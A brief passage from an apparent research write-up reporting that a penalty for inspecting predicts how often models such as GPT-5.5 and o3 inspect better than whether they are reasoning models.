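These results suggest that whether a model is a reasoning model poorly predicts how often it will inspect, just as it poorly predicted how much coding agents read before editing. The penalty for inspecting is a better predictor. Adding a 60-point penalty lowered inspection by 67 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 82 for o3, several times the overall gap of 20 percentage points between the two models.
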